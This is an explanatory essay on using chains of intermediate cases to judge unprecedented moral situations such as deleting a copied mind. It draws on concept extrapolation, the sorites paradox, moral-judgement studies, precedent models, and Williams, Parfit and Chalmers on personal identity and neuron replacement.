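# Chains of intermediate cases for judging unprecedented moral situations

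## What a chain of cases is and what it is for

A chain of intermediate cases is a method for judging a moral situation that nobody has met before. The judge starts from a case on which people already agree, changes it in small steps until it becomes the new one, and records the verdict at each step. People might use the method for questions that no court or custom has had to answer, such as whether anyone may delete a mind copied into software, or what rights and duties belong to a person enhanced far beyond the human range.

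An AI system that learns its values from human judgements learns them from cases humans have already judged, but new cases keep arising.

### Where human judgement runs out

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) explain the gap with the word "death" in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer on the problem. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a person whose heart stopped never responded again, and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to replace hearts, and patients whose hearts had stopped went home. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Doctors now use brain death instead, and Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if anyone learns to rebuild a brain.

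They think almost every human concept outside mathematics is likewise a bundle of features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, they call it "model splintering". Their remedy is "concept extrapolation", which extends the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When people's values depend on the concept, this is called "value extrapolation".

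In the moral version of the problem, a situation lies beyond the real and imagined cases about which people have firm or even vague preferences. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who wrote the primer with three others, calls such a situation morally underdefined. His test case is a company whose AI chief executive makes semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders keep the few that exist, which turn out to be kind listeners and very good personal assistants. Armstrong designed the story so that an honest reader would want more time and information before judging it.

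In one historical example, Lincoln and his predecessor extended precedents in different ways to deal with secession. The American constitution seemed to forbid secession, but nobody had settled whether a president could act to stop it. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers and prevented it.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic about how people cope with such cases. He thinks they seldom reach disastrous conclusions, at least when they have to carry out their own plans. But he warns that their answer may depend heavily on which analogy comes to mind first and on how they heard the story. For example, a reader who thinks of pets will find the teddy bears harmless enough, while one who thinks of masters and servants probably won't.

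*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* contains a simple version of the worry. Someone who has only ever seen small black dogs moves to a place that also has wolves and Saint Bernards, and she stretches "dog" to cover them all. Once she is used to that, she moves to a place with every kind of animal and ends up with a category of dog-wolves. If she had gone straight from the small black dogs to the full range of animals, she would have ended up with dogs. A reader who commented on the piece found the general claim plausible but the dog example unconvincing. That is fair, since a thought experiment shows only that this could happen. The example is still relevant to chains, because a chain is a series of such extensions, each made by someone who has got used to the last.

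There may also be more than one good answer, because people can extend a concept in different ways without making a mistake. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for a podcast on AI alignment, Armstrong points out that the old idea of temperature led directly to two later ones, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

These cases matter more because copied minds may not stay fictional. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI capable of research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that people would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Some of those decisions concern digital beings, such as what counts as death for a being that can branch into diverging copies or be restored with its memories from an earlier stored version, and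 how to add up the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. They think societies may soon need laws on such matters, and they show that obvious rules can fail. For example, giving each copy one vote would give most political power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest.

Their timetable is a forecast, and they write more about AI systems than about scanned humans, though the question about death applies to both. They also warn that intuitions carried over from humans and animals could badly mislead people about digital minds. This is awkward for the method described here, because nearly all the settled cases from which a chain could start involve humans or animals.

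One option is to avoid unprecedented situations altogether. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong considers a race of beings bred to enjoy slavery. Slaves are not normally willing, so much of what people think about slavery doesn't apply to these beings. He sees no point in freeing them, but still thinks it better never to create them. His rule is to treat a situation as bad if it separates things that a strong preference assumes go together, unless other considerations outweigh that penalty. This is sensible advice about whether to copy a mind, but it helps much less once the copy exists and someone must decide whether to delete it.

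### The parts of a chain

A *chain* is an ordered series of cases, each slightly different from the one before. It begins at an *anchor case*, which has a settled and well-supported human verdict, and ends at the *target case*, which is unprecedented. A *link* is two neighbouring cases together with the difference between them. A *verdict* is a judge's answer to one moral question about one case, and that question has to stay the same along the whole chain. A *verdict curve* plots the verdicts in order, as shares of yes answers or as ratings.

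Here is a small chain about whether it would be wrong for a hospital to save money by making sure a patient never wakes, against her known wishes.

| Case | The patient's situation | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor) | She is under anaesthetic for a routine operation. Her heart is beating and a machine breathes for her. | Switch off the machine |
| 2 | She is in the middle of a heart transplant. She has no beating heart and a machine circulates her blood. | Switch off the machine |
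| 3 | Her heart has stopped and most of her brain is gone, but the hospital holds a complete scan from which it could regrow the brain in living tissue. | Delete the scan |
| 4 (target) | As in case 3, except that the hospital can bring her back only by running the scan as software. | Delete the scan |

The order follows Franklin and colleagues' history of "death", with one more step added at the end. Case 1 is a safe anchor, since nobody seriously defends killing a sleeping patient to save money. Case 2 is nearly as safe, because heart transplants are now ordinary. Cases 3 and 4 have no precedent. The jump from case 2 to case 3 is far too big, and a serious chain would need many cases in between.

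The method also assumes that there are always cases in between. Armstrong told AXRP that new situations lie on a continuum, from the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car to a change in the basic categories people use to describe the world. If he is right, a case that looks wholly alien may still have a series of less alien cases leading up to it. He also says that at the far end it can be quite unclear what to do, and having intermediate cases does not change that.

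### Three things a chain can show

People build chains for different purposes and do not always say which. In the hospital example, suppose 100 people judge each case separately, and 99 call the act wrong in case 1, 98 in case 2, 75 in case 3 and 45 in case 4.

The most ambitious purpose of a chain is to carry the anchor's verdict over to the target. Someone who argues this way reasons that the act is wrong in case 1, that if it is wrong in case 1 it is also wrong in case 2, and so on to the last case. She might never ask anybody about case 4. The argument is attractive because it yields a verdict where people have no intuitions, or where an AI system is judging in their place.

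The argument works only if the verdict on the anchor is right and every link holds. With four cases, she can defend each link on its merits, for instance by arguing that a heartbeat does not matter if the patient will recover without it. Nobody does that for four hundred cases, so in a chain that long she relies on the *tolerance principle*, the general claim that a small enough difference between two cases never changes the verdict.

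A more modest purpose is to find where the verdict changes. In the invented figures, a majority calls the act wrong up to case 3 but not at case 4. This use does not depend on the tolerance principle, and a sharp change would be evidence against it. It does require judges who can form a view of each case on its own, including the strange ones, and whose answers do not merely reflect the order in which they saw the cases. The cases must also be closely spaced, because a fall of 30 points between two neighbours could be a sharp change or a gradual one that the chain was too coarse to show.

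Even when a chain of cases is used to locate precisely where people's judgements change, the result is a fact about those people. If 55 people out of 100 see nothing wrong with deleting the scan in case 4, it does not follow that the hospital may delete it. That conclusion also requires the premise that people's judgement is still reliable so far from anything they know.

The remaining purpose is to find out which feature changes the verdict. Only the material changes between cases 3 and 4, from living tissue to software, so the drop from 75 to 45 looks like an effect of the material. The drop from 98 to 75 is much harder to explain, because any of three changes between cases 2 and 3 could account for it. The patient loses most of her brain, what remains of her mind moves into a file, and the hospital's act changes from switching off a machine to deleting data.

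Armstrong describes the same difficulty in machine learning. He and his colleagues built a set of pictures in which every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had the word "sad". A system trained on these pictures can't distinguish a reward based on the face from one based on the word, because both fit perfectly. Only pictures in which the face and the word don't match can separate the two possibilities, and even then somebody has to decide which one the reward was meant to follow. A link serves the same purpose as those mismatched pictures when it changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

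Finding the feature therefore assumes that each link changes only one thing and that a feature's effect does not depend on what has changed before it. The dog-wolves example is relevant to the second assumption. Perhaps software bothers people only once the original brain is gone. In a chain that changed the material first, by replacing parts of a healthy brain with electronics, the drop might come at a different point.

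### The heap of sand

Carrying a verdict along a chain of cases has the same form as the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

- Starting premise: a million grains of sand make a heap.
- Tolerance premise: if some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.
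- Conclusion: a single grain of sand makes a heap.

Let H(n) mean that n grains make a heap. The starting premise is H(1,000,000), and the tolerance premise is that H(n) → H(n − 1) for every n greater than 1. Applying the tolerance premise 999,999 times gives H(1). Each application is a very simple inference, from A and "if A then B" to B. The starting premise is plainly true and the tolerance premise looks true, yet the conclusion that one grain makes a heap is absurd.

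According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the puzzle needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. Such a series is called a *sorites series*. The same puzzle arises for the word "thin". *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997) gives the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If a thin man always stays thin when he gains an ounce (the tolerance premise), then this man will still be thin after he has gained 6,400 ounces, or 400 pounds. Graff writes that philosophers commonly agree that the argument shows the tolerance premise to be unacceptable, but she does not think that rejecting it is enough to solve the puzzle. Theories of vagueness differ over what else a solution needs.

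We can divide the gap between cases 2 and 3 into a thousand steps, where each patient has lost slightly more of her brain than the one before and the scan can replace what she has lost. No single step seems able to make a wrong act permissible. The tolerance principle therefore implies that deleting the scan in case 3 is as wrong as switching off the machine in case 2.

The conclusion may be true, but this argument has the same form as the one about the sand. The sand argument is harmless because everybody already knows that one grain is not a heap, and so can tell that the argument went wrong somewhere. We have no such knowledge about a stored mind to check the conclusion against, which is why someone wanted a chain of cases.

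The same reasoning also works in reverse. A hospital may delete an ordinary brain scan, which is far too coarse to bring anyone back, when it needs the disk space. If the scan had a tiny amount of extra detail, surely the hospital may still delete it. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that the hospital may delete a complete scan. The two chains are equally gradual but lead to opposite verdicts about the same file, so at least one contains a bad step, and checking the steps one at a time will not reveal which.

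A long chain of cases can still be sound. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of a successful extrapolation runs from the words "all men are created equal" to votes for women, a conclusion the writers did not intend. He sees a fairly straight line through history and morality from one to the other, and few people now think it ended in the wrong place. A critic in 1800 could have used the heap paradox to object to the whole line of argument. The reformers would then have had to defend what each step changed, because showing that a step was small would not have justified it.

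## Choosing the judged cases to start from

Because a chain passes on any mistake about its anchor case, the anchor should be chosen carefully. A good anchor has a verdict that nearly everyone shares and keeps after thinking it over. It helps to know why people hold that verdict, and there should be no sign that the verdict depends on something morally irrelevant.

Many court decisions would be poor anchors, even though a judge has settled each one in public and given reasons. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, takes the explanation from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Most rules have a core of clear applications and a fringe of doubtful ones, and people mostly go to court over the fringe. The law reports are therefore full of cases that divided people and leave out the easiest ones, which never came before a judge.

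### How much people agree

Psychologists have measured agreement on small, everyday cases. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studied the rule against cutting in line, using 25 scenarios: 12 in a deli, 7 in a queue for a bathroom and 6 at airport security. In each, somebody had a reason to skip the line, such as a dropped spoon or a flight leaving in 20 minutes. Participants said whether skipping it was acceptable. Each participant saw only one of the three settings. The researchers kept the 301 of 407 participants who passed an attention check.

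Awad and colleagues found that the share of participants who said yes to cutting in line varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. If people had simply applied the rule "don't cut", nearly everyone would have said no every time. A rule that lets people cut unless they want the main thing the queue is for would have sorted the scenarios into two distinct groups. Participants also rated how cutting would affect everyone involved, and what would happen if everybody in that situation did it. Their answers about everybody doing it correlated most strongly with the verdicts.

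These scenarios do not make a chain, because they differ in several ways at once. The customer who dropped his spoon has already queued and isn't buying anything, while a diabetic who urgently needs sugar hasn't queued and is buying something. If people treat them differently, we can't tell why from this comparison alone.

MoralExceptQA has a cleaner design. *When to Make Exceptions*, by Jin, Levine and colleagues, presents this set of 148 short cases to test whether language models can predict human verdicts. It covers three rules, with 66 cases about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about jumping into a pool at a summer camp.

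In the property cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's property without permission. The stranger either offers Hank $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or threatens to kill his son. The damage ranges from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The study had 360 participants, with 60 judging each condition. The offers and types of damage form a grid, and each row or column is a short chain of cases in which only one of the two changes.

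| Case | Who said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 2 of 60 |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the line | 4 of 86 |
| A very small child makes a big but silent splash at a camp that bans such jumps to protect the art beside the pool | 19 of 60 |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar skips the line | 76 of 86 |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter to save his son's life | 52 of 60 |

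The windows and flight cases could serve as anchors for "wrong", and the diabetic and mural cases, a little less safely, as anchors for "acceptable". The splash case could not serve as an anchor for either verdict. Jin and colleagues turn each share into a yes or no for the models to predict, and they label the splash impermissible. That is reasonable for scoring a model, but a chain that began from the label would hide that nearly a third of the judges disagreed. No particular percentage makes a verdict settled, so it seems best to record the share with each anchor.

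All the participants in these studies lived in the United States, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to that population. They describe the rule about queueing as the product of a particular culture, while many cultures share the rule about property. People elsewhere may therefore be less likely to share the near-unanimous judgment about the traveller than the one about the windows. A question about copied minds could affect people everywhere, so its anchor should be a judgment that is more widely shared.

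### Whether the verdict lasts, and why people hold it

Surveys mostly record first answers. Awad and colleagues included a mild test of reflection, in which half the participants answered questions about who gains and loses before giving their verdicts, and half answered them afterwards. The verdicts did not differ significantly in any of the 25 scenarios. This is mildly reassuring, though with only about 100 people per setting, the test could have missed a modest shift. A harder test would be to give people the best arguments against their verdict and ask them again a month later. The verdict should also not depend on which case they saw just before.

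Even specialists can misjudge what is settled. Caputo notes that in 1993 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion decision, among the fixed points from which lawyers reason. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Sunstein meant fixed points in law, though, and the decision never had the near-universal moral support that an anchor needs.

Even a lasting verdict is hard to extend if nobody knows the reason for it. Hart's example, which Caputo retells, is a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the example alone which parts of his father's behavior to copy. The camp cases in MoralExceptQA show the same difficulty. Some participants read that the camp banned the jumps because splashing ruined the art, and others read that the noise distracted the children making it. A child who jumps silently but splashes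 a lot defeats the ban's purpose in the first version but not in the second. Someone who knew only that the camp forbids jumping wouldn't know how to judge her.

The needs of a chain conflict with a respected idea about law. Sunstein observes that people often agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the principles behind it. He considers these "incompletely theorized agreements" one of the strengths of legal reasoning, because they let people with different values live with the same decision. His argument is good when the next case resembles the last one.

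When people agree on a starting case for different reasons, their agreement is much less likely to survive a long chain. Suppose three people agree that a hospital must not kill a patient under anaesthetic to save money. One cares about the years she would lose, another about her wish to wake, and the third thinks that nobody may destroy a living human body. These reasons could easily lead them to different verdicts on deleting a scan of her brain, and their agreement about the patient would not reveal this. Whoever picks the starting case should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and expect disagreement at the link where those reasons no longer support the same verdict.

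### Firm verdicts with suspect causes

A verdict can be unanimous, lasting and well explained, and still be unreliable because of where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave him a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but he no longer has any reason to hold it.

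An *evolutionary debunking argument* treats moral beliefs in the same way. Its premises are that natural selection did much to shape human values, and that selection rewards survival and reproduction whether or not the resulting values are correct. The conclusion is that those values lack justification. If this is right, wide agreement would not justify them, because the same evolutionary influence would have shaped nearly everyone's values. Reflection might not help much either, since people would be testing one evolved value against others.

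Dale and Saad distinguish global arguments, which target all moral values, from local ones, which target a particular group. A global argument would leave a chain with no anchors. Local arguments have targeted the desire for retribution, self-interest as a basic value, and the preference for one's own species. Dale and Saad also describe a hypothetical local argument about digital minds. If people turned out to be biased against such minds merely because human ancestors had only certain kinds of partner to cooperate with, the bias would be no evidence that digital minds matter less.

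A conservative reply is that if accepting an argument would mean giving up a huge part of what people believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. This reply has some force against global arguments but little against local ones, because accepting a local argument would mean giving up much less.

Another reply is that there is no independent moral truth for our evolved beliefs to miss. The philosopher Sharon Street holds that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgements. On this view morality is rather like etiquette, and nobody thinks that the history of table manners debunks them. Dale and Saad doubt that this escapes the problem. On a view like Street's, moral facts might be whatever people would accept after careful, fully informed reflection. If reflecting on the evolutionary origin of, say, the belief that wasting food is always wrong would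 lead people to drop it, then that origin counts against the belief. They add that evolution may also have distorted people's views about the nature of morality.

More practical replies are to correct the suspect value or to avoid relying on it. A chain can avoid relying on it by starting from an anchor whose verdict does not depend on it. Last section's reversed chain began with an ordinary brain scan, which a hospital may delete to free disk space. The anchor looks sound if people accept the deletion because such a scan could never bring anyone back. But if they accept it because they see anything on a disk as a mere thing, they may be showing the bias that Dale and Saad imagine. A survey could separate the two explanations by also asking whether the hospital may delete a file that could bring someone back.

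A successful debunking argument also doesn't establish the opposite verdict. Like the discovery about the pill, it lowers confidence and leaves the question open. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, and they would rather AI systems err towards changing their values too little, because a wrong revision could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, whereas overseers may be able to correct one that revises too little. The same caution applies to anchors. A well-supported local argument is a reason to look for a second anchor that doesn't share the suspect value. A global argument counts equally against all anchors, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

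### Building a stock of judged cases

Finding anchors one at a time is slow. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to collect judged cases in bulk, so that an AI system could use them as precedents. The paper uses the example of people asking a chatbot for legal advice.

1. The researchers gather *seed cases*. They collected 33, many from a legal advice forum on Reddit. One comes from the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users, who sells user data, runs ads and wants to know what his legal strategy should include.
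2. Experts name the features that matter. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops and discussed which kinds of chatbot response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether children play, what data it collects, what its terms of service say and whether its advertisers collect data too.
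3. A language model writes variations. GPT-4 receives a seed case, one of these dimensions and a number *n*, which sets how many new cases it writes and how finely they differ.
4. Members of the public judge the results. Each sees a case with five possible responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, for possible harm to themselves and for possible harm to others who ask the same question. They can also edit cases that are confused or unrealistic.

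The third step very nearly builds a chain. With the advertisers' conduct as the dimension and *n* set to 3, GPT-4 produced one case in which the advertisers collect no data, another in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and a third in which they share it with the company. A larger *n* would give smaller differences between neighboring cases.

When GPT-4 generated the published variations, it also reworded the parts that were supposed to stay the same. Caputo describes each generated case as exactly like its seed except on one dimension, but the company's "millions of users" became "a wide user base" in one version and "a large footprint" in another, and the owner's open question about legal strategy became a question about privacy law, advertising rules and consent. These differences are probably harmless here, but in a chain about the moral status of a copied mind, a stray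 change from "she" to "it" could affect the verdict by itself. A person should therefore compare neighbouring cases word by word.

Seed cases also need to be judged by the public before they can serve as anchors. Feng and colleagues deliberately choose questions on which values conflict, and only those judgements can show which of the resulting cases are settled. They warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome, or if the case leaves out a detail that the answer depends on.

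Around spring 2024, Caputo reported that nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model, though the team planned to. He has since begun working with them. In the journal version of his article, he also cites a study by two of the team, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, which evaluates how well people and language models make decisions when they reason from precedents.

Caputo's main objection is to having experts choose the dimensions. Following Sunstein, he points out that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so comparing them depends on which similarities count. If experts decide that, the repository can cover only what they already thought important. He would instead have members of the public choose principles such as fairness, have a model generate cases that test each principle, and ask people whether each application is right. A case becomes a fixed point when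 people who chose different principles reach the same verdict on it.

The objection is stronger for unprecedented cases than for legal advice. Feng and colleagues identify experts by their degrees, licences and professional practice, and nobody has professional experience with copied minds. But Caputo's remedy wouldn't produce a chain by itself. Cases that all test fairness may differ in dozens of ways, and someone would still have to arrange them so that only one feature changes from each case to the next.

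### Cases that an anchor settles without a chain

Sometimes one judged case is enough to settle a new one. Almost everyone thinks Hank may not break his neighbour's windows for $100. If demolishing the house would be worse for the neighbour, and the pay and everything else stay the same, Hank may not do that either. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger".

John Horty, a philosopher who builds formal models of legal precedent, has made the idea exact. In the simpler models, a case contains *factors*, facts that each favour one side. An earlier decision binds a new case if the new case has every factor that favoured the winner, and no factor for the loser that the earlier case lacked. Other models use *dimensions*, which come in degrees. The new case gets the same verdict as the anchor case if its value on every relevant dimension favours that verdict at least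 as much as the anchor's value does.

The anchor case is the diabetic in the deli, and the verdict is that he may skip the line. The three dimensions below are features that the queueing studies varied, but the details are invented.

| Case | Harm if the person has to wait | Delay to the others | Has already queued? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | He will feel ill | 1 minute | No | Acceptable |
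| New case 1 | She will faint | 30 seconds | Yes, but got the wrong order | Acceptable, by the rule |
| New case 2 | He will faint | 10 minutes | No | The rule gives no answer |

New case 1 is stronger than the anchor on all three dimensions. New case 2 is stronger on the first, weaker on the second and equal on the third. Perhaps stopping someone from fainting is worth ten minutes, but the anchor doesn't establish that, so somebody has to weigh the two.

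The rule does not need the tolerance principle, which assumes that small differences are harmless, because it allows no difference that weakens the support for the verdict. A thousand steps that follow the rule are as safe as one, but they are unnecessary, because the last case supports the verdict at least as strongly as the first and the rule can compare the two directly. A chain is useful only when at least one step weakens the support for the verdict or changes the case in a way that nobody knows how to rank.

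Unprecedented cases nearly always include such a step, partly because a new case is unlikely to be stronger than the anchor on every dimension. If it were equally likely to be stronger or weaker on each dimension, independently of the others, it would be stronger on all three one time in eight. With the five dimensions that the experts named for the game company, the chance is one in 32. More anchors improve the odds, but a truly new case is also likely to have features that none of them shares.

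The hospital example shows the more serious difficulty. Suppose the relevant dimensions are the patient's chance of recovery, the clarity of her wish to wake and how little money her death would save. A patient who exists only as a scan could score higher than the sleeping patient on all three. The rule would then imply that deleting her is wrong, without any need for intermediate cases. Someone who thinks deletion is permissible will reply that the list omits the difference between a living body and a file. If the list includes that difference, and being a file gives the patient a weaker claim, the rule gives no answer. Leaving it out assumes that the difference doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

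People may disagree about how some new features affect the strength of a case. If the hospital holds two identical scans, one person may think deleting one is less serious because the patient can still come back. Another may think each scan has its own claim to be run. Until they settle this, they can't say whether the case is stronger than one with a single scan.

An anchor covers more new cases when the reasons for its verdict are known. Horty has also modelled precedents in which the court's stated reason counts as well as its decision. If people allow the diabetic to skip the line because of his medical need alone, their verdict also covers a new customer who has the same need but lacks the other points in his favour, as long as nothing counts against her that didn't count against him.

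Some anchors also settle more new cases than others. Under the a fortiori rule, the most useful anchor is the weakest case on which people still agree, because more new cases will be at least as strong. But agreement tends to fall as cases get weaker. Killing a healthy sleeping patient is a very safe anchor for "wrong", and few new cases are as clear. Killing a patient with a one in ten chance of waking would settle more cases, if enough people still judged it wrong.

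## Building the steps: from an ordinary person to a copied mind

Once there is an anchor, someone has to write the cases that lead from it to the target. The invented example below begins with an ordinary adult and ends with one of two computer copies of a mind, a year after the copies' lives began to differ. For each case, judges decide whether ending the being without its consent would be as wrong as killing an ordinary adult.

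| Case | The being | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (anchor) | An ordinary adult | | |
| C1 | She hears through a cochlear implant | A device in her inner ear passes sound to the nerve as electrical signals | Her whole brain |
| C2 | A prosthesis does the work of one brain region | Electronics enter the brain itself | The other regions, her memories, her behaviour |
| C3 | Silicon chips do the work of half her neurons | She has much less living brain | The pattern of signals in her brain, her body |
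| C4 | Chips do the work of all her neurons | The last living neurons go | As at C3 |
| C5 | The chips sit in a cabinet and control her body by radio | The hardware is somewhere else | The chips, her body, her surroundings |
| C6 | A computer simulates her body and the world around her | She loses her living body and physical surroundings | The hardware that runs her mind, her memories, her character |
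| C7 | A second machine runs the same mind and world in lockstep | An exact copy exists | Everything about the first machine |
| C8 | The two copies' lives have differed for a minute | They have had different experiences | Both machines, their shared past |
| C9 (target) | Their lives have differed for a year | They have grown further apart | As at C8 |

From C7 on, the question is about ending one copy while the other carries on.

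In all ten cases, she wants to go on living, her friends can visit or call, her death would be painless, and nobody has saved a backup. If the builder leaves such details out, readers will supply their own, perhaps different ones for different cases. Someone who assumes that software always has a backup might judge C6 less serious for that reason alone.

At C0 the answer must be yes, because the question compares the case with itself. A judge who says no has probably misread the question. The answer at C1 is almost as certain, since many people already have cochlear implants and nobody thinks killing them is less wrong. The cases from C2 on are hypothetical.

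Using "she" throughout suggests that the same person persists from C0 to C6, so a careful builder would test "she" and "it" on separate groups of judges.

### The size and order of the steps

Most of these links change one feature, but in C6 she loses both her body and her surroundings. An extra case could separate these changes by having the chips control a robot in the ordinary world, so that she would lose her living body but keep her surroundings.

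Sometimes a builder deliberately changes several features in one step. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* discusses arguments in ethics where each step trades a slight loss of one kind for a large gain of another, such as a slightly lower quality of life for many more people. A chain about copied minds could do the same by adding ten years to a person's life expectancy each time she lost some living brain tissue. Judges might then accept every step, but the builder couldn't tell whether they thought the lost tissue was unimportant or that the extra years made up for it.

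Very small steps are impractical. A human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, so a judge who considered replacing them one at a time, at one case a second, would need more than 3,000 years. It makes more sense to start with a few widely spaced cases and add more between neighboring cases that get different verdicts.

Only some of the steps have to come in a fixed order. C6 has to come before C7, because two machines with bodies in the ordinary world would receive different signals almost at once and would no longer be in the same state. But the builder could simulate her body before replacing her neurons, and that choice can affect where the verdict changes.

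Take a judge who thinks a being counts fully as long as it has either a living brain or a living body. These are his answers:

| | Living body | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Yes | Yes |
| Silicon brain | Yes | No |

In the chain above, she loses her living brain first, so his answer changes when she loses her body, and he would seem to care about bodies. If she lost her body first, his answer would change when she lost her living brain, and he would seem to care about brains. Asking him about all four combinations reveals his actual rule. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten such features, so this is worth doing only for features that seem likely to interact.

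This judge applies one rule to each case separately, so he reaches the same verdict on the last case by either path. Judges who carry their verdict forward from one case to the next may reach different verdicts on the last case depending on the path.

### One operation, two descriptions

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *The Self and the Future* (1970). He described one procedure in two ways, and many readers reach opposite verdicts on the two descriptions.

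In the first description, two people, A and B, enter a machine. Afterwards A's body has B's memories and character, and B's body has A's. Before they go in, the experimenter tells them that one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each has to say, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money and which should be tortured. If A expects to wake up in B's body, he will ask for that body to get the money. The person who later wakes up in B's body will remember making that request and be glad if the experimenter honoured it. It seems natural to say that A and B have swapped bodies.

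In the second description, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have lost all your memories, and he will have given you a new character and a false past that match somebody else's. None of this seems like a reason to stop being afraid, and losing your memories may even seem like one more thing to fear. Yet A went through the same changes in the machine.

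Williams connected the two descriptions with a short chain. In each case, A faces torture after the operation.

1. The operation wipes out A's memories.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It also gives him invented memories.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. A machine copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine also puts A's character and memories into B.

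If A should fear the torture in the first case, it is hard to say at which step he should stop fearing it. The last step, for example, changes only B. The chain therefore suggests that A stays with his body. But the last case is the machine from the first description, where A seemed to go with his mind.

Whether a person survives being copied doesn't settle whether killing the copy is wrong, because the copy might be a new person whom it would still be wrong to kill. But the example shows a risk in any chain of cases, since readers who start with the threat of torture may reach a verdict on the last case that they would reject if they considered it on its own.

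Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, extended the idea with three series of cases, which he called spectra. According to Pomona College's course notes *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), his *psychological spectrum* repeats Williams's argument. Your mind changes by tiny amounts while your body stays the same. If you would survive one such change, it seems you would survive them all, so you seem to go where your body goes. In the *physical spectrum*, your body changes by tiny amounts while your mind stays the same, and the same reasoning suggests that you go where your mind goes.

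In Derek Parfit's *combined spectrum*, your body and mind change together in small steps until the person at the far end has a body and mind like Greta Garbo's. If no small step could end your existence, you would survive as Garbo. Parfit rejects that conclusion because nothing of you is left. He concluded that in some of the middle cases, whether you survive is an empty question, with no further fact that would answer it.

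Changing one feature at a time therefore has a drawback, because the unchanged features still support the old verdict. The links from C1 to C4 resemble Parfit's physical spectrum, because her memories and character never change. If judges still say yes at C4, they have shown that living neurons aren't necessary when the rest of her life is intact. Judges of a chain that erased her memories but left her brain alive might say yes just as firmly, and they would seem to care only about tissue.

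The best precaution is to reach the target by at least two paths. Another path to C6 starts with a scan of a living adult, which a computer runs while she goes about her life. She later dies of natural causes, and by then the program could be in exactly the state C6 describes. Judges who have seen her alive beside the program may regard it as a replica, while judges who have followed the gradual replacement may regard it as her. If the two groups disagree about ending the program, neither verdict is much use until somebody works out which path misled people, or whether the program's history matters.

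### Replacing the neurons

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers has a well-known argument about the steps from C2 to C4. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle of organizational invariance. A system's *functional organization* is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. According to this principle, any two systems that share this pattern in enough detail have the same conscious experiences. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of those experiences, such as the redness of red.

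1. Suppose the principle is false, and that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, has no experiences at all.
2. Imagine a series of systems between Chalmers and Robot. In each, chips replace slightly more of the neurons, and every chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. All the systems then have the same functional organization and behave in the same way.
3. Experience is vivid at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
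4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature contains a break like that.
5. If it fades, there is somebody in the middle, called Joe, whose experiences are faint. At a basketball game he sees pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, yet he says and believes that he sees bright red. Joe is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
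6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers accepts that an opponent can hold out by believing in somebody like Joe, and he does not call this a proof. John Searle, a philosopher who doubts that the right organization is enough for a mind, suggested another kind of middle case, in which the patient notices in horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the horror has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the new thoughts.

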